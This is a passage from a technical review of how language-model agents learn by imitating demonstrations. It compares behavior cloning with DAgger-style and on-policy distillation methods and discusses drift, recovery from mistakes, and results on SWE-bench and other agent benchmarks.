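Gandhi and colleagues studied models pretrained on ordinary text, mainly on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started out about equally bad at it. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results and backtrack, while Llama rarely did.

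The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained these behaviors. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning brought Llama up to Qwen's level. When the fine-tuning instead used solutions of the same length filled with placeholder text, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement. Solutions that contained the right behaviors but reached a wrong answer worked as well as correct ones.

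In a further experiment, Llama also matched Qwen after continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, followed by reinforcement learning. The text was rich in backtracking, verification and similar behaviors, and another model had rewritten it as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama did not match Qwen when the continued pretraining used a control set of the same size with few such behaviors.

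These experiments show that imitating a small amount of text can give a model a habit of backtracking. They don't show how much the habit helps without rewards, because the gains came after reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already occurs in successful attempts. Wrong solutions may have been good enough to imitate because the rewards could later reinforce the attempts in which backtracking led to a correct answer. An agent trained only by imitation has no such second stage, so the quality of the corrections should matter more.

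### When imperfect demonstrations do harm

Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, got the opposite result from Ye and colleagues. They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on invented crafting tasks. The agent has 20 turns to combine items from an inventory into intermediate products, and these into a target item. The prompt does not contain the recipes, so the agent must learn them in training.

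With four styles of sound demonstration, the model completed 79.3% of tasks on average. Mixing in four styles of poor demonstration, while keeping the amount of data the same, lowered the average to 26.1%. With eight poor styles, it fell to 15.2%. The decline was steepest on long tasks. With four sound and four poor styles, the model completed 68% of tasks with up to five steps, 9% of those with six to eight, and 1% of longer ones. With eight poor styles, it completed none of the longest tasks, even with eight attempts at each.

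Men and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors that accumulate over a long task, but the poor demonstrations suggest a more specific cause. In the paper's example, the agent picks two items without reasoning and gets nothing. It is still picking this way at turn 20, and it runs out of turns. These demonstrations cover the states that follow a mistake, but they teach the agent to respond by guessing again.

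The guesses may have done more than waste time. Suppose each of an agent's turns had a 50% chance of being a harmless guess and was otherwise correct. The agent would finish a ten-step task within 20 turns roughly 60% of the time. The model succeeded on only 1% of long tasks, so either it guessed on well over half of its turns or a guess did lasting damage, for example by making further guesses more likely.

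The model retained the sound way of planning. On-policy distillation from a good teacher raised the average from 26.1% to as much as 42.7% for the equal mix, and from 15.2% to about 34% for the worse one. Reinforcement learning on long tasks did not improve the worse mix, because the model never completed a task and so received no reward.

Two other experiments in the study show that a model can fail at long tasks for lack of data, even if every demonstration is sound. A model trained only on tasks of up to five steps completed 90% of tasks that length, but only 0.4% of tasks with six to eight steps and none of the longer tasks. When all the medium-length demonstrations and 5% of the long ones were added to the training data, the model solved 11% of long tasks in at least one of eight attempts. Adding half of the long demonstrations instead of 5% raised this to 79%. Training on demonstrations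 that worked through the plan before each action also raised success on long tasks by 46 percentage points compared with training on the actions alone. In these cases the model lacked examples of long plans and the reasoning behind them, rather than examples of recovery from mistakes.

The model is tiny and had no other training, so the numbers are a poor guide to large language models. But failed demonstrations have also harmed a pretrained model. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 11,338 recordings of GPT-4 using WebShop, a simulated online store. GPT-4 had bought the right product in 4,106 of them. Training on all the recordings gave a success rate of 37.2%, and training on only the successful ones gave 46.4%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks about 20 steps long, the rates were 53% and 61%.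 With only a quarter of the WebShop data, both approaches reached 39.6%, perhaps because the failed runs also contained useful actions, which matter more when there is less data.

### Finding the useful part of a failed run

Discarding every failed run also discards the hardest tasks and some recoveries. In one WebShop run, GPT-3.5 was looking for a black wall lamp and clicked on a table lamp. It noticed the error and went back to the search page, but still failed the task. Llama's results on the same task are a small example of covariate shift, because it could complete the task from the beginning but not when Lan and colleagues started it on the table lamp's page.

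Their method, Exploring Expert Failures, looks for such recoveries by letting the learner take over at several points in an expert's run:

1. The learner tries to finish the task from the beginning and from regularly spaced states along the expert's run.
2. If it succeeds from one state but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between, and the later state needs a recovery.
3. If the learner succeeds again from a state further on, the expert's actions leading there probably contain that recovery.
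4. Fine-tuning uses the actions from the state that needed a recovery onward, and masks everything before it.

The method also finds good opening moves on tasks that the learner cannot yet solve. Using only GPT-4's recordings, it reached a 58.4% success rate on WebShop. The closest comparison was rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains on the expert's successful runs and then on the learner's own successful attempts. It reached 53.6% with the same number of attempts per task. On ScienceWorld, the method reached 68.5%, and rejection sampling fine-tuning reached 62.5%.

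Adding recordings of GPT-3.5 raised the WebShop result to 62.0%, although GPT-3.5 succeeds at only 23% of the tasks. A weaker expert may make mistakes more like the learner's, but this version also gave the learner almost twice as many attempts, which could explain part of the gain.

Masking matters in WebShop, although it made little difference for Ye and colleagues. In their data, a retraction immediately followed every mistake, and the correct step was still the most likely one. An expert in WebShop may act on a mistake for several turns, and the recording doesn't mark where the mistake began. Training on those turns would teach the learner to continue with a bad plan.

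### Repairing the learner's own mistakes

A teacher's recoveries are of limited use if the student makes different mistakes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on hardware verification in *LLM4Cov*. The agent writes a testbench, a program that exercises a chip design in simulation, and passes if its tests cover enough of the design. It can revise its draft three times after reading the simulator's output. The student was a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion.

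The student was trained in three stages. In the first, the teacher wrote the drafts and revised them. In the second, the student wrote the drafts and the teacher revised them. In the third, the student did both. At every stage, the researchers kept only revisions that improved coverage. The bad draft was part of the input and never a target, which has the same effect as masking it.

| Model | First draft passes | Passes after three revisions |
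|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 29.6% | 63.9% |
| Student before training | 13.7% | 28.4% |
| After the first stage | 45.5% | 60.2% |
| After the second stage | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| After the third stage | 48.2% | 69.2% |

The first stage mainly taught the student to write better first drafts. The later stages barely changed the first drafts but improved the revisions. Revision fixed about 27% of failed drafts after the first stage, 36% after the second, and 41% after the third.

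In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data and simulator time, the student's drafts with the teacher's revisions were better training material than data from the teacher alone, so extra training alone does not explain the gains. Choosing the student's worst drafts for revision also worked better than choosing its best or average ones. The gain from the third stage is less certain because it is two percentage points on a benchmark of 83 designs.

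### Which methods are still pure imitation

Recovery data count as pure imitation only if nobody has to run the learner to collect them.

| Training data | Source of the mistakes | Source of the corrections | Needs the learner's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retractions (Ye and colleagues) | A program | The same program | No |
| Backtracking examples (Gandhi and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Only for the later reinforcement learning |
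| Segments of failed runs (Lan and colleagues) | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | The expert or the learner | Yes |
| Testbenches, first stage (Zhang and colleagues) | Teacher | Teacher | No |
| Testbenches, second stage | Student | Teacher | Yes |
| Testbenches, third stage | Student | Student | Yes |

The second testbench stage is close to DAgger because the teacher responds to states that the student has produced. Switching from student to teacher partway through a task applies the same idea. The third stage is closer to reinforcement learning because it uses the simulator's score to choose which of the student's own revisions to copy.

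Lan and colleagues' method ends with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the expert supplies many of the actions. But it also needs the learner's attempts, a success signal for each, and an environment that can restart from any chosen state. A developer who wanted to use only imitation could have a strong model read the failed transcripts and mark the mistakes for masking. The result would depend on how well that model identifies mistakes whose consequences appear several turns later.

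An agent trained only by behavior cloning can learn a good deal about recovery, but mostly from mistakes that someone else made or invented. Such examples may be enough for common failures, such as a missing package or a failed test, which look much the same whoever causes them. They are less likely to be enough for the agent's own misconceptions, which a stronger demonstrator may never have.

### Removing mistakes from the history

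Even an agent that knows how to recover may do worse when its transcript contains old mistakes. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of an agent's history taken up by failed actions and the resulting error messages. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no such content and in 6.7% of runs where it filled at least 40% of the history.

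Hard tasks cause more failed actions, which could explain much of this difference. But deleting the failed turns from the history improved the results, so those turns caused some of the harm. This agrees with the experiments in which planted errors made a model worse at addition.

Zhang and colleagues also kept old mistakes out of the history by showing their agent only its latest draft and the simulator's response to it. This raised the teacher's pass rate from 59.5% with the full history to 63.9%, while the untrained student's rate stayed at about 28%. The approach suits testbenches because the latest draft contains nearly everything the agent needs. But in a long debugging session, an agent that can't see its earlier failed attempts may repeat them.

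## Measured drift in coding agents trained by imitation

The simplest way to see how far a cloned agent drifts is to run it and its expert on the same tasks and compare the transcripts. To measure how much the drift hurts performance, one also has to train another student on data that include states the student itself reached, and see how much better it does than a clone. Researchers have done both kinds of experiment with language-model agents, many of them on programming tasks.

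### Comparing transcripts turn by turn

Lauffer and colleagues studied two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both cloned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose ten programming tasks at random and collected 50 rollouts from each student and from Claude.

Since practically no two transcripts are the same, they compared them with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers (here 4,096) so that similar texts get similar lists. They applied it to the whole history up to each turn. For every turn they then formed groups of ten histories per model, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group, and calculated the Fréchet distance between the student's groups and the expert's. In its usual squared form, this is

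$$F = \lVert m_S-m_E\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of a group. The first term measures how far apart the average histories are, and the second how differently the histories spread around their average.

Cloning did not keep either student near the expert's states. The distance between the students' histories and Claude's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising steadily. Random groups of Claude's own histories stayed very close to each other, so longer texts alone don't explain the rise.

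Drift is not necessarily harmful. A student that reads the files in a different order produces a different history and may still fix the bug. Each such difference stays in the transcript, so measured drift can grow even if the student is no more likely to make a mistake at turn 40 than at turn 4. Measurements at late turns also include only unfinished runs, so they are likely to overrepresent runs in which the student is stuck in a loop.

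In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured drift by calculating the teacher's perplexity on the student's words at each turn. Perplexity is high when the teacher assigns those words low probability. The students had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and worked in simulated households, science tasks and an online store. Under on-policy distillation, perplexity rose from turn to turn, and another 100 steps of training lowered it only slightly. The researchers conclude that the student's actions lead to situations unfamiliar to the teacher, where its guidance is less reliable. But perplexity would also rise if the student acted worse at later turns while the teacher's guidance remained reliable.

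### Letting the expert finish the student's runs

To test whether correcting the drift helps, Lauffer and colleagues let the student start a task and the expert finish it. They call the resulting runs *on-policy expert corrections*. The switch comes at a random turn between 0 and 30. The software rewrites the history in the expert's format, without indicating that another model took the earlier steps. Training uses only runs that pass all the tests, and it masks the student's turns.

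In one of these runs, the task was to repair yamllint, a program that checks configuration files, which failed to apply a setting when the user wrote it as a list. The student spent most of its 29 turns rereading the same three source files, 50 lines at a time. Claude took over, read the rest of one file, and found that the code accepted only a single string for the setting. It wrote a script to reproduce the bug and then fixed it.

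Unlike in DAgger, only the expert's first action responds to a history produced entirely by the student. Its later actions respond to histories that increasingly contain its own actions, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply. The advantage is that every run reaches an end result that tests can check.

The main results are for a 32-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 2,000 of Claude's trajectories. The benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. To solve an issue, the agent must write a patch that passes the project's tests.

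| Further training of the 32B student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 more cloned trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 cloned trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 cloned trajectories | 40.0% |

With almost the same amount of data (second and fourth rows), replacing about a third of the clones with corrections gained four points, or 20 tasks. With about 2,000 trajectories in total, the gain was 23 tasks.

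Each score comes from one trained model, and a score near 40% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points from chance alone. Differences in the test setup can also shift scores by as much as the effect being measured. An earlier 32B clone of Claude had a published score of 40.2%, but solved only 36.4% of tasks when Lauffer and colleagues ran it. Their comparisons all use one setup, so they are more trustworthy than comparisons between papers.

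It is less clear that the gain came from covering drifted states. If it did, later switches should help more, because the student has strayed further by then. Lauffer and colleagues trained on equal numbers of runs with switches at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30, and the models solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the tasks. The solve rate rose with later switches, as expected, but the highest and lowest results differ by only eight tasks. Fewer runs should also end in a loop. Among failed runs that ended without a patch, GPT-5, acting as a judge, classified 50% as stuck in a loop after cloning alone and 54% after the best mix.

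During data collection, 62.3% of runs passed when Claude finished what the student had begun, compared with 36% when the student worked alone on tasks from the same set. Most of the student's early mistakes must therefore have been recoverable, at least for a strong expert, which makes the cliff example a poor model of these tasks.

### The harm from copying the student's own successes

Masking the student's turns raised the share of tasks solved by the best 32B mix from 31.8% to 40.0%. Without masking, the expert's work brought almost no benefit. This may be because the student also learned from its own mistakes in successful runs. The yamllint run ended in a successful patch, so training on it without masking would have taught the student to repeat its 29 turns of aimless reading.

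Training on runs that the student had completed alone was worse still for the 32B model, whose performance fell severely even though every run had passed the tests. When credit is based on the test result, every turn of a successful run gets the same credit, including the detours, and the logarithmic loss then makes all of them more likely. Training the smaller model on its own successful runs had little effect, and masking made no difference to its score.

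The extra filter against repetitive runs raised the score at both model sizes. It removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. For the 32B model, this affected only 3.6% of the runs, but leaving them in lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%. For the 7B model, on a different selection of tasks, leaving the repetitive runs in lowered the score from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% the model had achieved before this training.

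Training an agent to copy its own successes sometimes helps. It did in the WebShop experiments and in the last stage of the hardware-verification study, where useless revisions got no credit for a later success.

### Mixing student and teacher within a run

Li and colleagues used a method closer to DAgger. At each turn, the teacher acts with probability $\beta$ and the student with probability $1-\beta$. The student trains on the action the teacher would take at every turn, regardless of which one acts.

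Training had five rounds of 512 tasks each. $\beta$ was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three, so the teacher took 72% of the turns on average. Even in the last three rounds, the student kept control for an average of only 1.7 turns at a time. In a second version, the student acted alone for up to 40 turns and the teacher then finished the task. This is much like the method of Lauffer and colleagues, except that the teacher also labeled the student's turns.

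The students were Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, excluding 34 tasks that failed to build.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behavior cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
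| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing (DAgger-style) | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger-style training scored 4.4 points higher than cloning for the smaller student and 6.4 points higher for the larger one. Cloning alone had already raised their scores by 11.7 and 15.7 points, over 70% of the total improvement in both cases. With 466 tasks, the standard error of each score is about two points, so models with similar scores could easily change rank. However, the DAgger-style model also scored highest at both sizes on a separate set of 100 tasks.

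Much of what the clone learned was to finish tasks and submit patches. The untrained 4B model submitted a patch for only 52% of the tasks, while the clone did so for 98%. The share of submitted patches that were correct rose only from about 21% to 23% with cloning, compared with 28% after DAgger-style training. Cloning may have improved the quality of the work more than these figures suggest, since the untrained model may have finished mainly the easier tasks.

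The comparison also favors DAgger in the amount of data. For cloning, the teacher attempted each of the 2,338 training tasks once, and Li and colleagues kept only the 684 runs that passed the tests. DAgger-style training started from 2,560 runs and dropped only those without a valid patch. The teacher's workload was similar, but the student may have trained on more than three times as many runs. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of training samples, the 4B clone leveled off at about 20% on 100 of the benchmark tasks, while the DAgger-style model reached 26%. More cloning data therefore probably wouldn't have closed the gap, although a difference of about six tasks out of 100 is weak evidence.

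The reinforcement learning result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The method was trained on a published set of 293 tasks, an eighth as many as the other methods had. The students also started with success rates of about 10%, and the method has nothing to learn from when all eight attempts at a task fail.

### Disagreement on the student's own states

Li and colleagues also measured how much student and teacher disagree on states that the student reaches by itself. They used the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over tokens:

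$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_E(a\mid s)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the student and teacher give every token the same probability, and large if the student favors tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. This is close to what the recoverability bound requires, since it measures error on $d_\pi$ rather than on the expert's states.

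For the 4B student, the divergence started at about 0.27. Cloning first reduced it to 0.10, but with more training data it rose to 0.126. With DAgger-style training it stayed near 0.10. Li and colleagues interpret the rise under cloning as a sign of covariate shift. Overfitting could also cause it, because the student trained three times on a small set of demonstrations. Their measurement tracks disagreement over the course of training, while that of Lauffer and colleagues tracks it over the turns of a task.

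Even after the rebound, on states it had reached by its own actions, the clone disagreed with its teacher less than half as much as the untrained model did. Unlike the learner in the three-state example, the clone had learned a good deal about the states it drifted into.

### Retests with stronger students

*Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same 8B student and 30B teacher as Li and colleagues. Hou's team first taught the student the teacher's format for calling tools, then trained it with each method using three random seeds. They also tested a newer pair of 9B and 27B models on programming and on "deep research", where the agent answers questions by searching through documents.

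| Training | 8B student, programming | 9B student, programming | 9B student, research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 53.2% | 42.5% |
| Behavior cloning | 17.6% | 54.7% | 46.1% |
| On-policy distillation, all turns | 18.7% | 56.3% | 47.2% |
| On-policy distillation, one random turn | 20.3% | 57.7% | 47.1% |
| Their own method | 23.0% | 59.5% | 49.6% |
| *Teacher* | *43.0%* | *67.2%* | *57.8%* |

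Cloning again gave the weak programming student more than half of the best method's gain, but it gave the strong one only a quarter. A student that solves half the tasks can already use the tools and submit a patch, so it has less to gain from demonstrations. For such a student, the choice of training states may matter more than the first experiments suggest.

However, their method does more than add the student's states. The student begins only one in ten of the stored runs, and the teacher finishes those. The teacher then reviews each finished run and selects the 40% of its own turns that proved most important. During training, the current student writes a new response to the history before each selected turn. The teacher scores this response, but the software never executes it. Training skips updates where the teacher is uncertain.

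Hou and colleagues tested these parts separately on the 9B programming student. With histories from the teacher alone and none of the refinements, the student solved 53.7% of the tasks. Adding runs that the student had begun raised this to 55.1%, and choosing the important turns raised it to 57.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing which turns to learn from, and less came from adding the student's runs.

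*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that cloning can even make a model worse. The same 9B model solved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified in their setup before further training. Cloning a stronger teacher lowered this to 54.8% and also lowered the model's scores on two other programming benchmarks. On-policy distillation with the same training tasks raised the SWE-bench Verified score to between 60.5% and 61.7%.

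They had deliberately kept the teacher's failed runs to match the data for distillation, and they expect cloning only successful runs to work better. Hou and colleagues did filter their demonstrations, and their clone gained 1.5 points. We therefore can't attribute the loss to covariate shift alone. Another possible cause, suggested by He and colleagues, is that imitating another model's text disturbs habits a well-trained student already has.

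In another experiment, they recorded the original student's runs once and had the teacher score them once, instead of collecting new runs as the student changed. This worked about as well. On one set of training tasks, the two versions with fixed runs reached 60.2% and 63.7%, while the two with fresh runs reached 61.6% and 61.3%. For improvements of this size, one batch of the student's runs seems to be enough, without DAgger's repeated rounds.

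Nearly all the student models in these experiments are small. The largest, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters. He and colleagues trained it by on-policy distillation from a model of the same family, and it gained between 0.5 and 3.4 points on the three benchmarks. They did not train a model of that size by behavior cloning for comparison.

### Whose history and whose action

Most of these methods change several things at once. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) separated the effect of which model produced the history before a turn from the effect of which model wrote the action at that turn. In all cases, the student learned to match the teacher's probability for each token of the action. The teacher was a copy of the same model with written hints about the task, so the student was large enough to represent the teacher's behavior. The tasks were answering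 questions with tools, office work, household chores and online shopping.

The table shows the success rates for Qwen3-8B.

| History by | Action by | Questions | Office | Household | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | – | *17.2%* | *7.0%* | *37.2%* | *6.6%* |
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
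| Student | Student | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

The method in the first trained row is close to behavior cloning, and the method in the next row is close to DAgger. Across three models and four environments, switching to the student's histories changed the success rate by between −0.6 and +3.9 points, averaging about +2. The cloning-like training had already raised it by more than 28 points in every case, and by over 60 in most. Since teacher and student were the same model, these results may understate how much drift hurts a student that can't match its teacher.

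The last row, where the student produced both the history and the action, corresponds to on-policy distillation and had the worst result every time. In cases where the history contained an unresolved error, Gao and colleagues found that the 8B teacher's action was appropriate 80% of the time when it wrote the whole action, but only 56% of the time when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command. This drop may be why DAgger-style training did better than on-policy distillation in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

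Another test comes closest to showing covariate shift. Gao and colleagues took failed runs by an untrained 14B model and had each trained version continue from 100 faulty histories per environment. The version trained on the student's histories and the teacher's actions recovered most often. The cloning-like version did clearly better than the fully on-policy one when both started from the beginning, but it finished only about as many of the faulty runs, so its advantage disappeared in situations that a competent agent would not get into.

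Some of the damage comes from the transcript itself rather than from the state of the files or the simulated world. *State-OPD* (2026) found that removing the student's earlier reasoning helped teachers continue more successfully from the same situations, especially at later turns. In another controlled test, *UOPD* (2026) found that a single correction by the teacher raised success more at a turn where the teacher was uncertain than at a random one. Both results suggest that much of the damage comes from a few turns and the false beliefs written down at them.

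It is still unclear how best to mix student and teacher turns. Li, Zheng and colleagues gradually reduced the teacher's share of the turns from 100% to zero, and success rates were about four points higher than with plain on-policy distillation at all three student sizes. Keeping the teacher's share fixed brought no improvement for the one student they tested it on. In the programming experiments by Li and colleagues, the teacher always took at least 60% of the turns. Li, Zheng and colleagues did not include a clone, so their results don't show how much cloning hurts performance on the household, science and shopping tasks.

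### Whether the cost grows with task length

None of these training experiments varied the horizon while keeping the kind of task the same. The programming runs were fairly short. Li and colleagues allowed up to 100 turns, but their students usually stopped within about 40. The 9B agents of Hou and colleagues averaged 85 turns. Gao and colleagues limited runs to 15 or 32 actions, and the benefit of the student's histories showed no clear relation to run length. It was as large in shopping, which took about eight actions, as in household tasks, which took about twice as many.

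A gap of a few points on one benchmark won't necessarily be the same on longer tasks. Suppose a long task consists of two independent tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, and the agent has to solve both. The 8B clone of Li and colleagues would then succeed 5.5% of the time and the DAgger-style model 8.9%. The gap shrinks from 6.4 points to 3.4, but the DAgger-style model's relative advantage grows from 27% to 62%. With four such tasks, the DAgger-style model would succeed more than two and a half times as often as the clone, though both would fail more than 99% of the time.

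The parts of a real long task depend on each other, and an agent may drift further in the second half than in the first. A direct test would be to train one model by behavior cloning and another with a DAgger-style method, both from the same teacher, then compare them on tasks of, say, 50, 200 and 800 turns. This would require a student good enough to finish some of the longest tasks, and a teacher to label the states it reaches in them. Those labels would take a lot of compute, since a teacher that labels turn 800 has to process the 799 turns before it.

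## How capable agents trained only by imitation have become, and what limits them

In mid-2025, published agents with about 32 billion parameters, trained only by imitation, solved around 40% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. By spring 2026, several such agents of the same size solved more than 60%. These runs take tens of turns, so drift does not prevent useful work at that length. Four limits could be holding the scores down: drift, the expert's skill, the learner's capacity and the number of demonstrations. A limit is *binding* if relaxing it would raise the score, and more than one can be binding at once.

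### Coding agents since 2025

A 32B model trained on *SWE-smith* data solved 40.2% of the benchmark in April 2025. Two months later, *Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 38.0% for a model trained on 8,209 successful trajectories.

The agents of 2026 differ mainly in how their developers produced the demonstrations. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) prompted a teacher model with the claim that there was some general type of bug near a randomly chosen function, and let it decide what to change. The teacher then described its change in the style of a request to the project and, in a fresh run, tried to reproduce the change from that description alone. This method works on any code because nobody has to write tests or plant a bug.

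Other teams turned real changes from public projects into tasks with tests. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built 100,000 tasks this way and trained on 71,498 trajectories. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) spent about $1.47 million building tasks, running teachers and discarding trivial or unsolvable tasks, which left about 13,000 trajectories. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) trained first on 300,000 transcripts in which the teacher could read and edit code but not run it, then on 13,200 in which it could also run code. *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) collected 207,489 trajectories in nine programming languages.

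| Source | Published | Demonstrations | Parameters | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | June 2025 | 8,209 | 32B | 38.0% |
| Shen and colleagues | January 2026 | 25,224 | 32B | 54.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | February 2026 | 71,498 | 30B | 64.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | March 2026 | about 13,000 | 32B | 62.4% |
| Ludwig and colleagues | April 2026 | about 313,000 | 32B | 62.2% |
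| Ahmad and colleagues | June 2026 | 207,489 | 30B | 61.7% |

Scores from different teams are only roughly comparable. When Ahmad and colleagues reran the agent that had scored 64.0%, it scored 59.2% in their setup. Ludwig and colleagues removed later versions of each project so that their agents couldn't look up the real fix, but it is unclear whether the agents they compare them with could.

The starting models also differ. Shen and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B, whose earlier training included reinforcement learning, and the best agent of Ahmad and colleagues started from a coding model that already solved 51.6%. Fu and colleagues' result of 62.4% best isolates the effect of imitation, because they started from a Qwen2.5 model that had only been pretrained. Most of the teachers that today's agents imitate learned partly by reinforcement learning, so the agents inherit skills that imitation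 alone did not discover.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Ludwig and colleagues list published agents by size and training method. Among the 32B agents from 2025, the best one trained only by imitation solved 52.2% of tasks. DeepSWE, trained by reinforcement learning, solved 42.2%, and the best agent trained with both methods solved 58.0%. Among the 2026 agents in the list, the best one trained only by imitation solved 62.4%, and the best one trained with both solved 61.4%.

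That near-tie doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds nothing, because the teams used different demonstrations. A better test is to take one model through both stages. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives the results of such a test on 270 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks:

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
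| Starting model | 31.9% | 2.3% |
| After imitation | 35.2% | 15.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 20.2% |

Imitation accounts for 30% of the total gain on the first benchmark and 75% on the second. The starting model could do almost nothing on SWE-bench Pro, and demonstrations quickly improve a model that weak.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a narrower skill, writing a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code. The agent succeeded 22.2% of the time before training, 39.6% after imitating a stronger model, and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. On this evidence, reinforcement learning still adds several points or more to the performance of an agent that has already learned from demonstrations.

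Results on terminal work are lower but have also risen fast. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of hard command-line tasks, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on generated demonstrations raised a 32B model's score from 3.4% to 27.4%. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) deliberately collected long demonstrations, averaging 53 turns compared with 4 to 16 in similar collections. Fine-tuning a 27B model on 2,852 of them raised its score by 14.2 points. In case studies with a budget of 12 hours each, the model continued experimenting after its first working solution and kept the changes that helped. The starting model was already a capable agent, so these cases show that imitation can extend an existing ability to do long tasks, but not that it can create that ability from nothing.

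### Earlier results in games

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II by imitating recorded human games before it began to play against itself. In 2019, Vinyals and colleagues reported in *Nature* that imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players, and that reinforcement learning raised this to 99.8%.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on internet videos of people playing Minecraft. Videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so a second model, trained on a small labeled set, inferred them. The agent had some basic skills. Further training, which included reinforcement learning, taught it to craft diamond tools, a task that can take a proficient person more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

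In chess, imitating a superhuman expert has produced a strong agent. *Stockfish*, the strongest chess program, searches through many possible continuations before it moves. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations and then played without search. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster strength. The network learned from evaluations of each move, which carry more information than a record of the moves played.

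The dungeon game NetHack, where a run can last tens of thousands of moves, remained much harder. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) found that the score of cloned agents rose smoothly with the computing power used to train them. The best one scored 1.7 times as high as the previous best agent trained from recordings, but still fell short of the expert it copied.

### The expert's own level

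Ludwig and colleagues report the clearest case of a student nearly matching its teacher. When neither model could run code, the 480-billion-parameter teacher solved 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified and the 32-billion-parameter student solved 57.7%. In that setting, more demonstrations from this teacher could add little unless the student surpassed it. When both models could run code normally, the gap was wider, with the teacher at 69.6% and the student at 62.2%.

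At the other extreme, *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) trained student models with 4 and 32 billion parameters on 2,970 successful runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. The teacher solved 88.2% of the benchmark, while the students solved 27.8% and 35.2%, so the teacher's ability clearly isn't what limits them.

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, this limit began to matter as the number of demonstrations grew. They used two teachers, which solved 50.5% and 60.8% of the tasks with the same restriction on transcript length. With 16,000 demonstrations, the two teachers' students performed almost equally well, at 46.6% and 47.1%. With about 25,000, the stronger teacher's student reached 49.5%, while the weaker teacher's student had stopped improving.

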